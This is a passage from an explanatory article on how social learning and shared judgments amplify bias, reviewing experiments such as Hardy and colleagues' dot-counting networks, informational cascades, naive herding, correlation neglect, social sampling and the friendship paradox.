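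A smooth curve may also understate the risk of lock-in. In *The marginal majority effect*, Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied people who choose in turn between two options after seeing how popular each is. An inferior option can keep a lead if, at some share above 50 percent, people choose it at a rate higher than that share. The researchers reanalyzed three experiments on political preferences, factual questions and matters of taste, and found that the chance of choosing an option can jump as soon as it gains even a narrow majority. Suppose people choose the inferior option 35 percent of the time when it is just behind and 55 percent when it is just ahead. Once it has 51 percent, its share tends to grow. In the experiments, lock-in occurred whenever this jump was large enough to offset the difference in appeal between the options, and rarely otherwise. The model of Hardy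 and colleagues has no such jump, so α*n*/4 = 1 marks the threshold only if people respond to counts gradually.

### Why accuracy can rise along with bias

The evidence γ and the bias β enter the formula only as a sum, so the network multiplies both by the same factor. Wanting green and seeing more green dots both make people say green more often, and the next generation cannot tell from the count which of the two raised it.

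*Bias amplification in experimental social networks is reduced by resampling*, a 2022 preprint of the study by Hardy, Thompson and colleagues, lists the estimated γ for each number of green dots in a picture. The table uses these values for a group in which everyone is paid for green and has a β of 0.371. The percentages are again calculated from the model, using average counts.

| Green dots of 100 | γ | γ + β | Says green alone | Says green in the long run | Correct alone | Correct in the long run |
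|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | −0.482 | −0.111 | 47% | 45% | 53% | 55% |
| 49 | −0.140 | 0.231 | 56% | 60% | 44% | 40% |
| 51 | 0.518 | 0.889 | 71% | 81% | 71% | 81% |
| 52 | 0.613 | 0.984 | 73% | 83% | 73% | 83% |
| Average | | | 62% | 67% | 60% | 65% |

On the pictures with more green dots, the evidence and the bias both favor green, and the network makes people much more accurate. With 48 green dots, the evidence opposes the bias but is slightly stronger, so the network still helps a little. With 49, the bias is stronger than the evidence, and the network makes people wrong more often. Averaged over the four pictures, the shares of green answers and correct answers each rise by about five percentage points.

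Accuracy improves because pooling eight answers reduces the effect of randomness in individual ones, which Hardy and colleagues describe as an increase in the signal-to-noise ratio. However, pooling does not change the ratio between γ and β. When the bias is stronger than the evidence in a picture, adding more generations or using larger groups makes the average answer worse.

### The assumptions behind the result

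Amplification requires that people in the network share a bias. If half of each generation wants green and half wants blue, and everyone sees the same count, the average count on an ambiguous picture stays at four of eight. People who want green then say green about 59 percent of the time in every generation. Smaller differences between people matter much less. The preprint gives a standard deviation of 0.465 for individual biases in the networks, and accounting for this variation lowers the rate for people judging alone by less than half a percentage point.

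Probability matching also matters because maximizers paid for green would all say green on an ambiguous picture, even alone, so a network could not make them more biased. But the fitted curve does not require people to literally match probabilities. Chance differences in what they notice during one second could produce similar variation in their answers.

Treating the picture and the count as separate evidence is reasonable if predecessors saw something the next person did not. In the experiment, the number of dots of each color stayed the same, but their positions and sizes changed, so each generation had a partly new view. If everyone had seen the same thing in the same way, the count would have added no information about the dots, and following it would have amplified both γ and β without good reason.

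The most important assumption is that people take the count at face value, treating four green judgments out of eight as neutral even though their predecessors wanted green too. Someone who knew how often people judging alone chose the rewarded color, both when it was more common and when it was not, would treat a count of about 4.5 as neutral and a count of four as evidence for blue. Eight people with the average bias of those judging alone, 0.268, would also produce a count of about 4.5 on an ambiguous picture. The first generation's bias would therefore add almost nothing, on average, for someone who read the count this way.

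## Experiments in which networks amplified bias

The model in the previous section predicts that people who share a bias and see one another's judgments will choose the favored answer more often than people who judge alone, and will also be right more often. In September 2019, Hardy and colleagues tested both predictions with 2,400 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

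### The dot experiment

Participants imagined they worked for a mining company and were looking for gemstones, such as green emeralds in blue water or blue sapphires in green grass. Each judged eight of the one-second dot pictures described earlier, in which one color always had a narrow majority of 51 or 52 dots.

A correct answer earned 50 points, or five cents. In the *motivated* conditions, participants also earned one point for every dot of an assigned color, whatever they answered. Earlier studies had found that people's hopes influence what they report seeing, an effect called *motivated perception*. Participants in the *neutral* conditions received a flat 400 points instead of the dot bonus, the same amount that motivated participants earned from dots over eight pictures.

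The answers cannot show whether the payment changed what people saw or only how they guessed when in doubt. This makes little difference to how bias spreads, because people in the next wave learn only what the previous wave answered.

Some participants in each payment group judged alone and others saw a count of earlier judgments, which made four conditions. Each condition had ten networks with eight waves of eight people. The first wave judged alone. The second wave in a network saw the count from a first-wave group with the same kind of payment, and each later wave saw the count from the wave before it. Because the networks and the people judging alone shared a first wave, differences between them could not come from chance differences in that wave. Sharing it also meant that each condition without social information had 640 participants, while each condition with it had 560. Participants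 made 19,200 judgments in total.

Every participant had a *marked color*, green for half of each wave and blue for the other half. In the motivated conditions, the marked color was the one that paid. Neutral participants did not know they had a marked color, which was used only in the analysis.

| Condition | Chose marked color | Correct overall | Correct when marked color was more common | Correct when other color was more common |
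|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, alone | 52.6% | 60.4% | 63.0% | 57.9% |
| Neutral, in networks | 51.2% | 65.4% | 66.7% | 64.2% |
| Motivated, alone | 56.2% | 60.8% | 67.0% | 54.6% |
| Motivated, in networks | 61.8% | 64.6% | 76.4% | 52.8% |

Both predictions held. Motivated participants in networks chose the paid color 5.6 percentage points more often than those judging alone. Their accuracy rose by 3.8 points.

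Neutral participants did not know about the marked color, so the figure of 52.6 percent probably reflects chance features of the displays. The dots varied in size, and in some pictures the marked dots will have been larger by chance. All four conditions used the same displays within a given network and wave, so the neutral groups are a better baseline than 50 percent. Relative to these groups, the payment raised choices of the marked color by 3.6 percentage points among people judging alone and by 10.6 points in networks.

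Judgments within a network depend on one another, so the result is somewhat less certain than it would be with the same number of independent judgments. If one wave happens by chance to favor the paid color on a particular picture, later waves tend to favor it too. The statistical tests allowed for lasting differences between networks, but not for these chance runs on single pictures. A rough calculation from the fitted model suggests that the runs could at most double the standard error of the network figure, from 0.7 to 1.4 points. The difference of 5.6 points would still be more than three times its standard error.

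### Counts translated into each person's color

Every wave contained four people who wanted green and four who wanted blue. If participants had seen the literal counts, the two biases would have mostly canceled out. Hardy and colleagues avoided this by expressing both the pictures and the counts in terms of each person's marked color.

Suppose a picture has 52 dots of the marked color. People whose marked color is green see 52 green dots and 48 blue ones, while the others see the same picture with the colors swapped. Three of the four people paid for green say green, and three of the four paid for blue say blue. Four people have then said green and four have said blue, but six of the eight have chosen their own marked color. In the next wave, a person paid for green reads that six of eight chose green, and a person paid for blue reads that six of eight chose blue. The count was still accurate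 information about the picture the next person would see, because the computer also recolored the pictures.

Each network therefore worked as if all its members wanted the same color. The experiment shows that a like-minded group amplifies its bias, but not that a mixed group would. The recoding also rules out the possibility that the overall increase arose because people generally notice green more easily than blue. That tendency would raise choices of the marked color for half of the participants and lower them for the other half.

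A drawback is that the statements participants read about other people's choices were true only after translation. Hardy and colleagues avoided the translation in a later experiment by paying everyone in a network for the same color. They again found more bias in networks than among people judging alone.

### Accuracy rose only where the bias pointed the right way

The table also shows that motivated networks became more accurate only on pictures where the paid color was more common. Hardy and colleagues found this in supplementary analyses they had not planned before collecting the data. Accuracy on the other pictures fell by 1.8 points, a decline small enough to be due to chance.

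Seeing counts raised accuracy in the neutral networks on both kinds of picture, by 3.7 and 6.3 points. Participants in the motivated networks, who shared a bias, got no measurable benefit from the counts when the unpaid color was more common.

The average gain of 3.8 points depends on the mixture of pictures, half of which favored the paid color. If the small decline on the other pictures is real, the network would leave average accuracy unchanged if about one picture in six favored the paid color, and would reduce it if fewer did. People whose hopes are usually wrong could therefore lose accuracy by consulting one another.

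Another possible explanation for the increase in bias is *priming*. The screen showed colored icons before each picture, and seeing green icons might make green dots easier to notice, regardless of what participants learned about other people's opinions. Tied counts provide a way to test this. When four people had chosen each color, the computer randomly reported either that four of eight chose green or that four of eight chose blue, which gave participants the same information but showed them different colors.

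Motivated participants in networks made 792 judgments after a tie. Seeing green in the report raised their log-odds of saying green by 0.05, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Being paid for green instead of blue raised those log-odds by 0.76. This is about twice the average individual lean of 0.371, as the model implies for two groups that lean in opposite directions.

The estimate for the displayed color, based on 792 judgments, has a standard error of about 0.16, so an effect as large as that of one additional predecessor (0.232) would be hard to rule out. The later experiment added 3,758 ties and gave an estimate of zero. Larger majorities color more of the icons and might still cause priming, but these results make it unlikely that priming explains most of the increase.

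### Messages that change as people retell them

Earlier experiments on social amplification mostly had people pass messages, rather than counts, along a chain. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015), Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier studied how risk grows along such chains. Hardy and colleagues cite the study as evidence that sharing information can do harm.

Mendonça (2020), in *The social amplification of bias*, extended the idea to several errors of judgment using *serial reproduction*. In this method, one person recalls or answers something, and the response becomes the material for the next person. The hypothesis was that each person adds a little bias to the message, so that it becomes more biased the further it travels. Experiments with European and American participants supported this in four areas:

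- risk perception
- illusory correlations, which are links that people see between unrelated things
- denominator neglect, the tendency to notice how many cases there are but not out of how many
- cognitive reflection problems, which have an obvious answer that is wrong

The effect appeared whether participants estimated frequencies, recognized items from a list or freely recalled a text, so it is unlikely to come from one way of asking questions.

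A message can change because people forget selectively or because they adapt it to a listener. *Many Mickles Make a Muckle* used transmission chains to study selective forgetting, and presents evidence that existing gender stereotypes re-emerge as people pass information on. Some researchers also use this effect for measurement. In *The ROCK Tool*, they passed words from memory to memory until the bias toward familiar categories was large enough to show how people organize them.

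Bias can grow along a chain without anyone becoming more biased than they would be alone. If a chain of samplers starts with an accurate message that contradicts their prior, bias appears to grow from one person to the next, although the chain is only returning to the prior. In the dot experiment, the motivated participants were more biased than they would have been alone, since they chose the paid color more often than people who saw the same pictures without social information.

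Social information also amplifies people's tendency to gather too little data before reaching a conclusion, according to an abstract by Sulik, Efferson and McKay reprinted in *Bias Training* (Lewis, 2021). This could not happen in the dot experiment, because everyone saw each picture for one second. When people decide for themselves how long to look, a count of earlier judgments might increase bias in two ways, by strengthening their leaning and by leading them to gather less evidence against it.

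### Inherited designs

Evidence from outside a chain of people should limit how far the chain drifts toward a bias. Thompson and Griffiths tested this in *Human biases limit cumulative innovation* (2021) with 1,250 people who designed virtual arrowheads. Of these, 1,000 tried to earn as many calories as possible on a virtual hunt. Each saw the previous person's arrowhead for three seconds and rebuilt it from memory by adjusting its width and length. They then tested four variations, saw the scores and chose a final design, which the next person inherited.

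The best arrowhead scored 1,000, and designs scored less the further they were from it. The best shape differed between the four environments, each with 25 chains of ten people. The remaining 250 participants, also in 25 chains of ten, only rebuilt what they saw and received no scores. In theory, iterated learning should make their arrowheads reflect people's prior expectations about shape. These arrowheads averaged 103.2 pixels wide and 107.5 long, which Thompson and Griffiths took as an estimate of the prototype people had in mind.

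| Best width and length (pixels) | Distance from prototype in width and length | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 75, 75 | 28, 33 | 856 |
| 115, 75 | 12, 33 | 883 |
| 75, 115 | 28, 8 | 934 |
| 115, 115 | 12, 8 | 950 |

People scored highest when the best arrowhead resembled the prototype. All the differences between average scores were statistically significant except the one between the two lowest. The four tasks were otherwise equally hard, because the score fell at the same rate in each as a design got further from the best one.

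Their model explains why the chains stopped short of the best design. When a person rebuilds an arrowhead of width *x* from memory, the result shifts toward the prototype by a fraction λ of the distance. Testing variations shifts it toward the best width by a fraction *r*. The expected change in one generation is then

λ(prototype − *x*) + *r*(best width − *x*)

The chain settles where the two shifts cancel out, which is at

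*x* = (λ × prototype + *r* × best width) / (λ + *r*)

The chains end at a weighted average of the design people expect (the prototype) and the design that works best. In the experiment, the weight on the best design was 0.33 for width and 0.34 for length, so the chains moved about a third of the way from the prototype to the best design. When the best width was 75 pixels, this implies designs a little over 90 pixels wide. Memory therefore shifted designs toward the prototype about twice as strongly as practice shifted them toward the best shape.

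Adding more generations would not have helped, since scores stopped rising after the third. Each new person learned something from practice but also reintroduced the same distortion. Thompson and Griffiths used simulations to check that imperfect search alone was not enough to produce the pattern. Each simulated person tried four random designs near the one they inherited and passed on the best. Without a bias, these chains approached the best arrowhead in all four environments, and in 912 of 1,000 simulated experiments the environments did not differ significantly after the fifth generation.

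This experiment shows that a shared bias can persist even when people see evidence repeatedly, but it does not show amplification of the kind found in the dot experiment. The final designs lay between the prototype and the best arrowhead, and scored higher in every environment than designs by people who could rely only on memory. No group searched without an inherited design, so the results cannot show whether inheriting one made people more or less biased.

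### Favorites that emerge without an initial bias

In all of these experiments, people started with a bias or acquired one from a payment. In *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning*, Gao and Bai (2025) asked whether a group can come to favor an option that nobody preferred at the start. PNAS Nexus published the study in 2026 as *Rational Social Learning Makes Group Hiring More Efficient and Biased*.

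In the main experiment, 2,000 online participants played hiring managers. In each of 50 rounds, they hired from one of ten groups of candidates, which differed only in the color of their icons, and learned whether the hire succeeded. Successes increased their pay. Some participants saw only their own results, while others were in networks of ten and saw every member's choices and results.

When one group of candidates was better than the rest, people in networks earned 17 percent more than people who worked alone, because they found the best group sooner. When all ten groups were equally good, sharing brought no such benefit, but in more than 78 percent of runs, people in networks gave a single group over half of their hires in the last round.

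Gao and Bai measured concentration with entropy, which is highest when hires are spread evenly. Entropy was 48.5 percent lower in networks than among people working alone. This is the difference between dividing hires equally among about 8.5 groups, for people working alone, and among about three, for people in networks. The wide spread among people working alone suggests that participants had no strong shared preference for particular colors.

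Early luck can produce such favorites even if everyone reasons well. Suppose hires from groups A and B both succeed half the time, but three of the first four hires from A succeed and only one of the first four from B does. A learner who initially thought every success rate equally likely uses *Thompson sampling*, a standard strategy for balancing familiar options against untried ones. The learner randomly draws a success rate for each group from their current beliefs and hires from the group with the higher draw. After these eight results, they choose A about 90 percent of the time.

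If ten such learners work alone, they have different luck, so some favor A and others favor B. If they share results, all ten have the same evidence, and about nine hire from A in the next round. They soon learn A's true success rate but collect little new evidence about B, so B's unlucky early results continue to lower their estimate of it.

Gao and Bai simulated networks of ten learners who use this strategy with ten equally good groups. After 1,000 rounds, a few groups together had received over half of the hires, and some had received less than 1 percent. When the learners worked alone, each group received about 10 percent. Networks of agents based on the language model GPT-4o concentrated hiring even more, giving about 80 percent of hires to one group.

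The simulation matters because the human experiment cannot separate learning from conformity. One participant described watching other people's choices and having "followed their lead," which is different from weighing their results. The simulation included no motive to conform, yet its learners still developed favorites. Their entropy fell by only about 0.4 bits, however, compared with 1.5 for the human participants. People may therefore have also followed one another for reasons other than learning, although the comparison is rough because the simulation ran for 20 times as many rounds.

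Kommersant's *Предвзятость при коллективном найме* (2026), a Russian newspaper report on the published study, describes a further experiment in which 400 participants with recruiting experience or related education chose interns from ten universities. Two of the universities were equally good and better than the rest. These two supplied 56 percent of hires when people chose alone and 82.4 percent when they shared information. With sharing, however, one of the two supplied 69.6 percent of hires and the other only 12.8 percent. Sharing thus helped people avoid the weaker universities, but they largely overlooked one of the two best. Early luck can explain the gap if the favored university varied from network to network. If it was usually the same one, participants may have preferred it from the start.

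This variation between networks distinguishes the two kinds of bias. In the dot experiment, the payment pushed every motivated participant toward their own color, and the networks amplified a bias already visible in people judging alone. Without the payment, seeing counts did not increase choices of the marked color. In the hiring experiment with equal groups, the favorite depends on early results, so different networks can settle on different groups. Averaged over many independent networks, each group would receive about a tenth of the hires. The favored group varies randomly between networks, but within a network the bias affects everyone in the same way, as a shared bias would. An actual labor market has only one history, so the two kinds of bias would be hard to tell apart there.

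The harms also differ. Amplifying a wish for green makes a network give more wrong answers when blue is more common. A network that settles on one of ten equally good groups hires workers who are just as productive as before, but it harms candidates from the other nine groups. More accurate beliefs about the favorite would not help them, because the network lacks evidence about the other groups. In Gao and Bai's simulations, hiring became less concentrated when learners explored more or began with optimistic expectations about every group, which gave them a reason to keep trying the neglected ones, but neither change eliminated the favorites.

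## Dependent and unrepresentative judgments taken at face value

A count of earlier judgments can be accurate and still mislead. Eight people who influenced one another, or who share a bias, provide less evidence than eight who judged independently. The visible judgments may also be unrepresentative of the group they come from. Someone who takes the count at face value overlooks both problems and passes the resulting error on to the next generation.

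### Cascades among people who reason correctly

When judgments depend on one another, a whole population can choose wrongly even if everyone reasons correctly. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) imagined 100 people who choose in turn between two restaurants. Everyone initially believes there is a 51 percent chance that restaurant A is better. Each person also has a private *signal*, such as a tip from a friend, that favors one of the restaurants. Signals can be wrong, but all are equally reliable.

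Ninety-nine of the signals favor B, but the one person whose signal favors A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers the first person's signal, which cancels out her own, so she goes to A because of the slight initial preference for it. The third person learns nothing from her choice, because she would have gone to A whatever her signal. He is therefore in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him, so all 100 people go to A.

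*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes an *informational cascade*, which begins when a person's best choice, given what others have done, no longer depends on their own private information. From then on, choices reveal no new information, so the cascade continues until something outside it changes.

Banerjee's example also shows how a sequence can amplify a very weak bias. Suppose the restaurants are equally good, so each signal is as likely to favor A as B. People choosing alone would follow their signals and go to A half the time, because the initial 51 percent preference for A is too weak to outweigh a signal. In a sequence, a cascade toward A starts if the first signal favors A, but a cascade toward B requires two B signals in a row. If the first signal favors B and the second favors A, they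 cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first. The chance of a cascade toward A is therefore 1/2 divided by 1 − 1/4, or two thirds.

If people start with no preference, a cascade begins once one restaurant is two choices ahead. In the example below, signals are right 70 percent of the time, and anyone who thinks the restaurants are equally likely to be better follows their own signal. The first two signals favor A and the next eight favor B. The last two columns give the probability a person would assign to A being better, based only on earlier choices. The second-to-last column is for a person who reasons correctly, and the last is for one who treats every earlier choice as a separate signal.

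| Person | Signal | Choice | Probability of A, correct reasoning | Probability of A, every choice treated as a signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | A | A | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | B | A | 84% | 84% |
| 4 | B | A | 84% | 93% |
| 5 | B | A | 84% | 97% |
| 10 | B | A | 84% | 99.95% |

Each A signal multiplies the odds in favor of A by 7/3. The third person infers two A signals, which give odds of 5.4 to 1. A B signal of his own reduces them to 2.3 to 1, so he still goes to A. People who reason correctly know that he would have gone to A with either signal, so their estimate for A stays at 84 percent however long the line becomes. The ten signals together favor B by 161 to 1.

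The chance that a cascade favors the worse restaurant is 16 percent in this example. Bikhchandani and colleagues assumed that undecided people toss a coin, which hides more of their signals. If signals are right with probability *p*, the chance of ending up in the wrong cascade is then

(1 − *p*)(2 − *p*) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)]

The chance that a cascade settles on the wrong choice is 37 percent when each person's private signal is right 60 percent of the time, 25 percent when it is right 70 percent of the time, and 6 percent when it is right 90 percent of the time. People in a cascade are still right more often than they would be alone, but they leave most of the available evidence unused. Even with very weak signals, the chance that a cascade has begun after ten people is more than 99.9 percent.

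Banerjee pointed out that people who join the herd harm those who come after them by concealing their own signals. Everyone might therefore agree, before knowing their places in line, to stop the first few people from seeing one another's choices. If the ten people in the table had chosen without seeing one another's choices, the eleventh would have learned that eight of them preferred B.

Bikhchandani and colleagues emphasized that a cascade among people who reason correctly is also fragile, because it rests on so little evidence. If a newspaper review favored B and was as reliable as one private signal, the odds in favor of A would fall from 5.4 to 2.3. The next person with a B signal would then be undecided and would go to B.

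### Naive herding

The last column of the table shows what Eyster and Rabin (2010) called naive inference. A naive person understands that others act on their own information but forgets that they also learned from the people before them. After 100 people have gone to restaurant A, someone who reasons correctly infers two signals in its favor, while a naive person infers 100. Both go to A, but if the tenth person in the table were naive, they would need eight reviews like the one above, rather than one, to follow a B signal.

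Naive and correct reasoning lead to different answers when people can state exactly how confident they are. Someone who reasons correctly then needs only the latest statement, which already includes all the earlier signals. A naive person adds up all the statements. The second statement contains the first signal, so the third person counts that signal twice. The fourth person counts it four times: once from the first statement, once from the second and twice from the third. In log-odds, the belief of person *t* is

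own signal + Σ 2^(*t* − 1 − *s*) × signal of person *s*

where the sum covers everyone before *t*. The first signal always makes up half of the total weight, and the second makes up half of the rest.

For example, suppose the first signal favors A with 70 percent confidence and the next nine favor B with 60 percent confidence each. Someone who counts every signal once is 94 percent sure that B is better. The tenth naive person gives the first signal a weight of 256, as much as the other nine combined. Since the first signal is stronger than each of the others, this person is almost certain that A is better.

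Eyster and Rabin simulated lines of people whose signals ranged from worthless to almost conclusive. By the tenth person, 11 percent of naive people were at least 95 percent confident in the wrong answer, compared with 0.2 percent of those who reasoned correctly. Even with later evidence, about 11 percent of the naive lines became certain of the wrong answer. If both answers are equally likely at first, someone who reasons correctly has at most a 1 in 99 chance of becoming at least 99 percent sure of the wrong one. When large errors are harmful enough, naive people would do better on average by ignoring everyone else.

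However, a naive person counts each signal only once, as someone who reasons correctly does, if people have separate evidence (unlike the jurors in the earlier example) and each sees only the person immediately before them. Participants in the dot experiment also saw only the preceding wave, so the bias that built up there did not come from counting the first wave's evidence repeatedly.

### Whether people notice repeated evidence

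In experiments, people often rely too little on others. Weizsäcker, cited by Eyster and Rabin, analysed 13 datasets and found that people followed their predecessors far less than would have been profitable. In *Not Learning from Others*, Conlon et al. (2026) had pairs of participants draw from an urn, discuss what they had found and guess privately what it contained. Participants' guesses responded 54 percent less to their partner's draws than to their own, even though the partners shared their earnings and could tell each other everything.

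This does not rule out naive herding. A person can give too little weight to other people overall and still give the earliest of them too much weight relative to the rest. Eyster and Rabin argue that this relative weight matters more than the overall weight for what people judging one after another eventually conclude. They also mention an experiment by Kübler and Weizsäcker in which more participants resembled naive reasoners than any other type.

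A simpler way to test for double counting is to give people reports that overlap in a known way. Suppose four sources independently estimate a number as 100, 20, 30 and 50, which average 50. Before reporting, each of the last three sources averages its own estimate with the first source's. A reader then sees 100, 60, 65 and 75, which average 75 because the first estimate is part of every report. A reader who knows how the reports were made can recover the original estimates and arrive at 50.

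Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, gave participants problems of this kind. They scored each person on a scale where 0 means correcting fully for the overlap and 1 means ignoring it. The median score was 0.68, equivalent to answering 67 in the example. In a group whose reports did not overlap, the median was 0.05, so participants could combine independent information well. The median was still 0.65 when higher stakes raised average earnings from about 10 to 19 euros.

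In a simpler version of the task, however, the median fell to 0.00. Most participants could do the math needed to correct for the overlap, but many approached the problem wrongly when it was moderately complex. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* also reports that directing their attention to the overlap and the original signals had a large effect. Scores varied widely, so the median doesn't show that some people corrected fully and others not at all. Outside the laboratory, readers of a count usually don't know who influenced whom, so attention alone would not enable them to correct it.

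Whalen, Griffiths and Buchsbaum (2018), in *Sensitivity to Shared Information in Social Learning*, told participants exactly where other people's information came from. An experimenter had filled a bag from one of two urns. Five sixths of the balls in one urn were red and five sixths of those in the other were blue. Three informants all said that the bag came from the red urn, and the participant then saw a blue ball drawn from it. How much the participant should trust the informants depends on what they knew:

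| What the informants knew | Evidence for red against blue | Probability of the red urn |
|---|---|---|
| Each saw a different ball and heard nobody | 3 balls to 1 | 96% |
| Each saw a different ball and heard those before | 2 balls to 1 | 83% |
| All saw the same ball | 1 ball to 1 | 50% |

These probabilities assume that informants name the urn they think is more likely. In the middle case, the third informant would have said red whichever color of ball they drew, so only the first two provide evidence.

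Participants trusted the informants significantly less when all three had seen the same ball. Whether the informants had heard one another made no significant difference to trust in this experiment or in a second one with 401 participants. People therefore noticed when informants shared a piece of physical evidence, but did not clearly notice when informants had influenced one another, as happens in a cascade.

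Whalen and colleagues suspected that the expected difference was too small to detect, so they designed a third experiment to enlarge it. They added one ball to each urn in a color missing from the other urn, so anyone who drew it would know which urn it came from. The third informant now contradicted the first two. If she had heard them, she probably had a very good reason to disagree, such as having drawn the revealing ball. Participants did side with the majority less often when the informants had heard one another. People can evidently take influence into account when someone openly resists it and the experimenter tells them who heard whom.

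Everyday life would require much more correction. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) note that when earlier people imitate one another, their choices become so redundant that later people should imitate very little. They consider it unrealistic to expect this of someone who sees all their neighbors choose the same restaurant, stock or drug.

### Copying that counts evidence once

People do not need to work out who influenced whom if they follow the right rule for copying. *Overcoming Individual Limitations Through Distributed Computation* (Hardy, Krafft and colleagues, 2022) describes one such rule, called *social sampling*. A learner picks a random member of the previous generation and compares that person's belief with some new evidence. The learner adopts the belief with a probability proportional to how likely the evidence would be if the belief were true. Otherwise, the learner picks someone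 else and tries again.

Let *x* be the share of the previous generation who believe a claim. Write *L*₁ for the probability of the new evidence if the claim is true and *L*₀ for its probability if the claim is false. In a very large population, the share of the next generation who believe it is

*xL*₁ / [*xL*₁ + (1 − *x*)*L*₀]

This is Bayes' rule with the popularity of the belief in place of the prior. If the belief's popularity in one generation reflects all the earlier evidence, its popularity in the next reflects that evidence plus the new generation's own. Nobody has to know the earlier evidence. It affects learners only through how often they meet someone who holds the belief, so they count it once.

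In the experiment that tested this rule, participants classified imaginary gemstones using laboratory results. A result was positive with probability 0.6 if a classification was true and 0.3 if it was false. Suppose half of one generation accepts a classification, and the next generation sees three positive results and one negative. That evidence is 4.6 times as likely if the classification is true as if it is false, so 82 percent of the new generation accepts it. If a third generation then sees two positive and two negative results, the share rises to 86 percent. Someone who applied Bayes' rule to all eight results at once would also be 86 percent sure.

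The experiment had 600 participants in three networks, each with ten generations of 20 people. Participants marked each of a gem's eight possible classifications as true or false. Participants after the first generation saw four new laboratory results and the answers of a random member of the previous generation. They could switch to another random member at any time.

Evidence accumulated only weakly over the generations. When the share of positive results in the latest generation was ten percentage points higher, the share of participants who accepted the classification was about nine points higher. The same increase in the share of positive results across all generations so far added only 2.4 points. Participants asked to see another person on only 19 percent of trials. A model that combined social sampling with people who used only the new results predicted the popularity of classifications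 somewhat better than models without social learning, with a mean squared error of 0.018 against 0.021 for the best of those models.

In a second experiment, 1,000 people designed spaceships after seeing a predecessor's design and which of its parts had failed. Social sampling predicted their choices better than plain copying in four of five conditions. Plain copying was the better predictor in the fifth, which had the most reliable evidence.

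The rule requires unbiased learners. If everyone leans toward a claim and so accepts it more readily, social sampling multiplies the claim's odds by that bias again in every generation, but counts each piece of evidence only once. With a lean of only 0.1 in log-odds and no evidence either way, the share of believers would rise from 50 to 73 percent in ten generations.

### When the visible judgments are not typical

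Social sampling also requires learners to meet a random selection of people. If people who believe a claim are 50 percent more likely to be seen than people who don't, the ratio of believers to non-believers grows by half every generation. Starting from an even split, 98 percent of people would believe the claim after ten generations, even with no evidence for it and no individual bias.

The visibility of a judgment often depends on the bias of the person who made it, because people who feel strongly about something may talk about it more. Suppose half of the participants in the dot task have no bias and the other half have a bias of 0.742 in log-odds, twice the average estimated for the networks. When judging an ambiguous picture alone, the unbiased half say green 50 percent of the time and the biased half 68 percent, or 59 percent overall. If the biased half share their judgments three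 times as often, 63 percent of the visible judgments are green. The visible judgments then make green answers look more common than they are, even though each one is reported truthfully.

The next generation responds to the inflated count. In the model from the dot experiment, with counts of eight judgments, people eventually say green 65 percent of the time if everyone shares equally. If the biased half share more, 72 percent of the judgments people see are green, and they eventually say green 68 percent of the time. A later section describes an experiment in which people with more bias shared more.

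*Homophily*, the tendency to associate with similar people, selects judgments differently. It can leave the population as a whole balanced while giving each person an unbalanced view of it. Suppose half of a population is paid for green and half for blue, and a share *w* of the judgments each person sees comes from their own side. If *p* is the probability that people choose the color that pays them, then on an ambiguous picture

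log-odds of choosing the paid color = β + α*n*(2*w* − 1)(*p* − 1/2)

When the groups are evenly mixed, *w* is 1/2 and the social term disappears. When they are completely separate, *w* is 1 and each side behaves like one of the like-minded networks in the experiment.

| Judgments seen that come from one's own side | Long-run choices of the paid color |
|---|---|
| 50% | 59% |
| 75% | 62% |
| 90% | 64% |
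| 100% | 66% |

These figures use the fitted values for the dot task and average counts. Half of all answers are green throughout, so a poll of the whole population would not show its two sides moving apart.

People can produce a similar effect by favoring those who agree with them, even when they see a varied set of judgments. In *Strategies for integrating disparate social information* (Molleman, Tump and colleagues, 2020), 95 participants estimated the number of animals in a picture, then saw three other people's estimates and could revise their own. The spread of the three estimates varied, but their average was always equally far from the participant's first estimate.

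When the three estimates were close together, participants moved 42 percent of the way toward the average of those estimates. When two were fairly close to the participant's own estimate and one was far away, they moved 37 percent. When one was very close and two were far away, they moved 28 percent and often kept their first answer. A single person who agreed with them therefore weakened the influence of two who did not. If participants had given all four estimates equal weight, including their own, they would have moved 75 percent of the way in every case.

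Participants who had not seen the picture gave answers close to the average of the estimates they were shown. They could combine several estimates, but did so differently when they had their own to defend. Simulations by Molleman and colleagues suggest that this habit can deepen polarization between groups, particularly when people mostly encounter like-minded others.

### The friendship paradox

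Even without homophily, and even if everyone shares equally often, some people are more visible because more people know them. This leads to the *friendship paradox*, in which people's friends have, on average, more friends than they do. In the following network of five people, Ann knows everyone, and Dan and Eve also know each other. Only Ann says green.

| Person | Friends | Number of friends | Average number of friends their friends have | Friends who say green |
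|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Ben, Cara, Dan, Eve | 4 | 1.5 | 0% |
| Ben | Ann | 1 | 4 | 100% |
| Cara | Ann | 1 | 4 | 100% |
| Dan | Ann, Eve | 2 | 3 | 50% |
| Eve | Ann, Dan | 2 | 3 | 50% |
| Average | | 2 | 3.1 | 60% |

People in this network have two friends on average, but their friends have more, because popular people appear in more lists of friends. Ann appears in four lists and Ben in one. The average friend has 3.1 friends if each person's list counts equally, and 2.6 if each of the ten entries in the lists counts equally. The second figure always equals the average number of friends plus the variance divided by that average, here 2 + 1.2/2, so it exceeds the average whenever some people have more friends than others.

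One person in five says green, but on average, 60 percent of a person's friends say green. If Ben were the only one who said green, that average would be 5 percent. Popularity therefore distorts perceptions only to the extent that it is related to the judgment, and it can make a judgment seem more or less common than it is.

The error in Ann's case has two causes. She accounts for four of the ten entries in the lists of friends, which raises the share of green from 20 to 40 percent. Two of her friends also have no other friends, so they see only Ann, and this raises the average from 40 to 60 percent. Someone who knew the whole network could remove both distortions by weighting each entry by one divided by the number of friends the listed person has. Each person would then count once, and the share of green would be 20 percent.

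Alipourfard, Nettasinghe and colleagues (2020), in *Friendship Paradox Biases Perceptions in Directed Networks*, examined this effect on Twitter, where users can follow people who don't follow them back. They compared how many users posted about a topic with how common the topic was in users' feeds, and found that some topics appeared much more popular in the feeds than they were.

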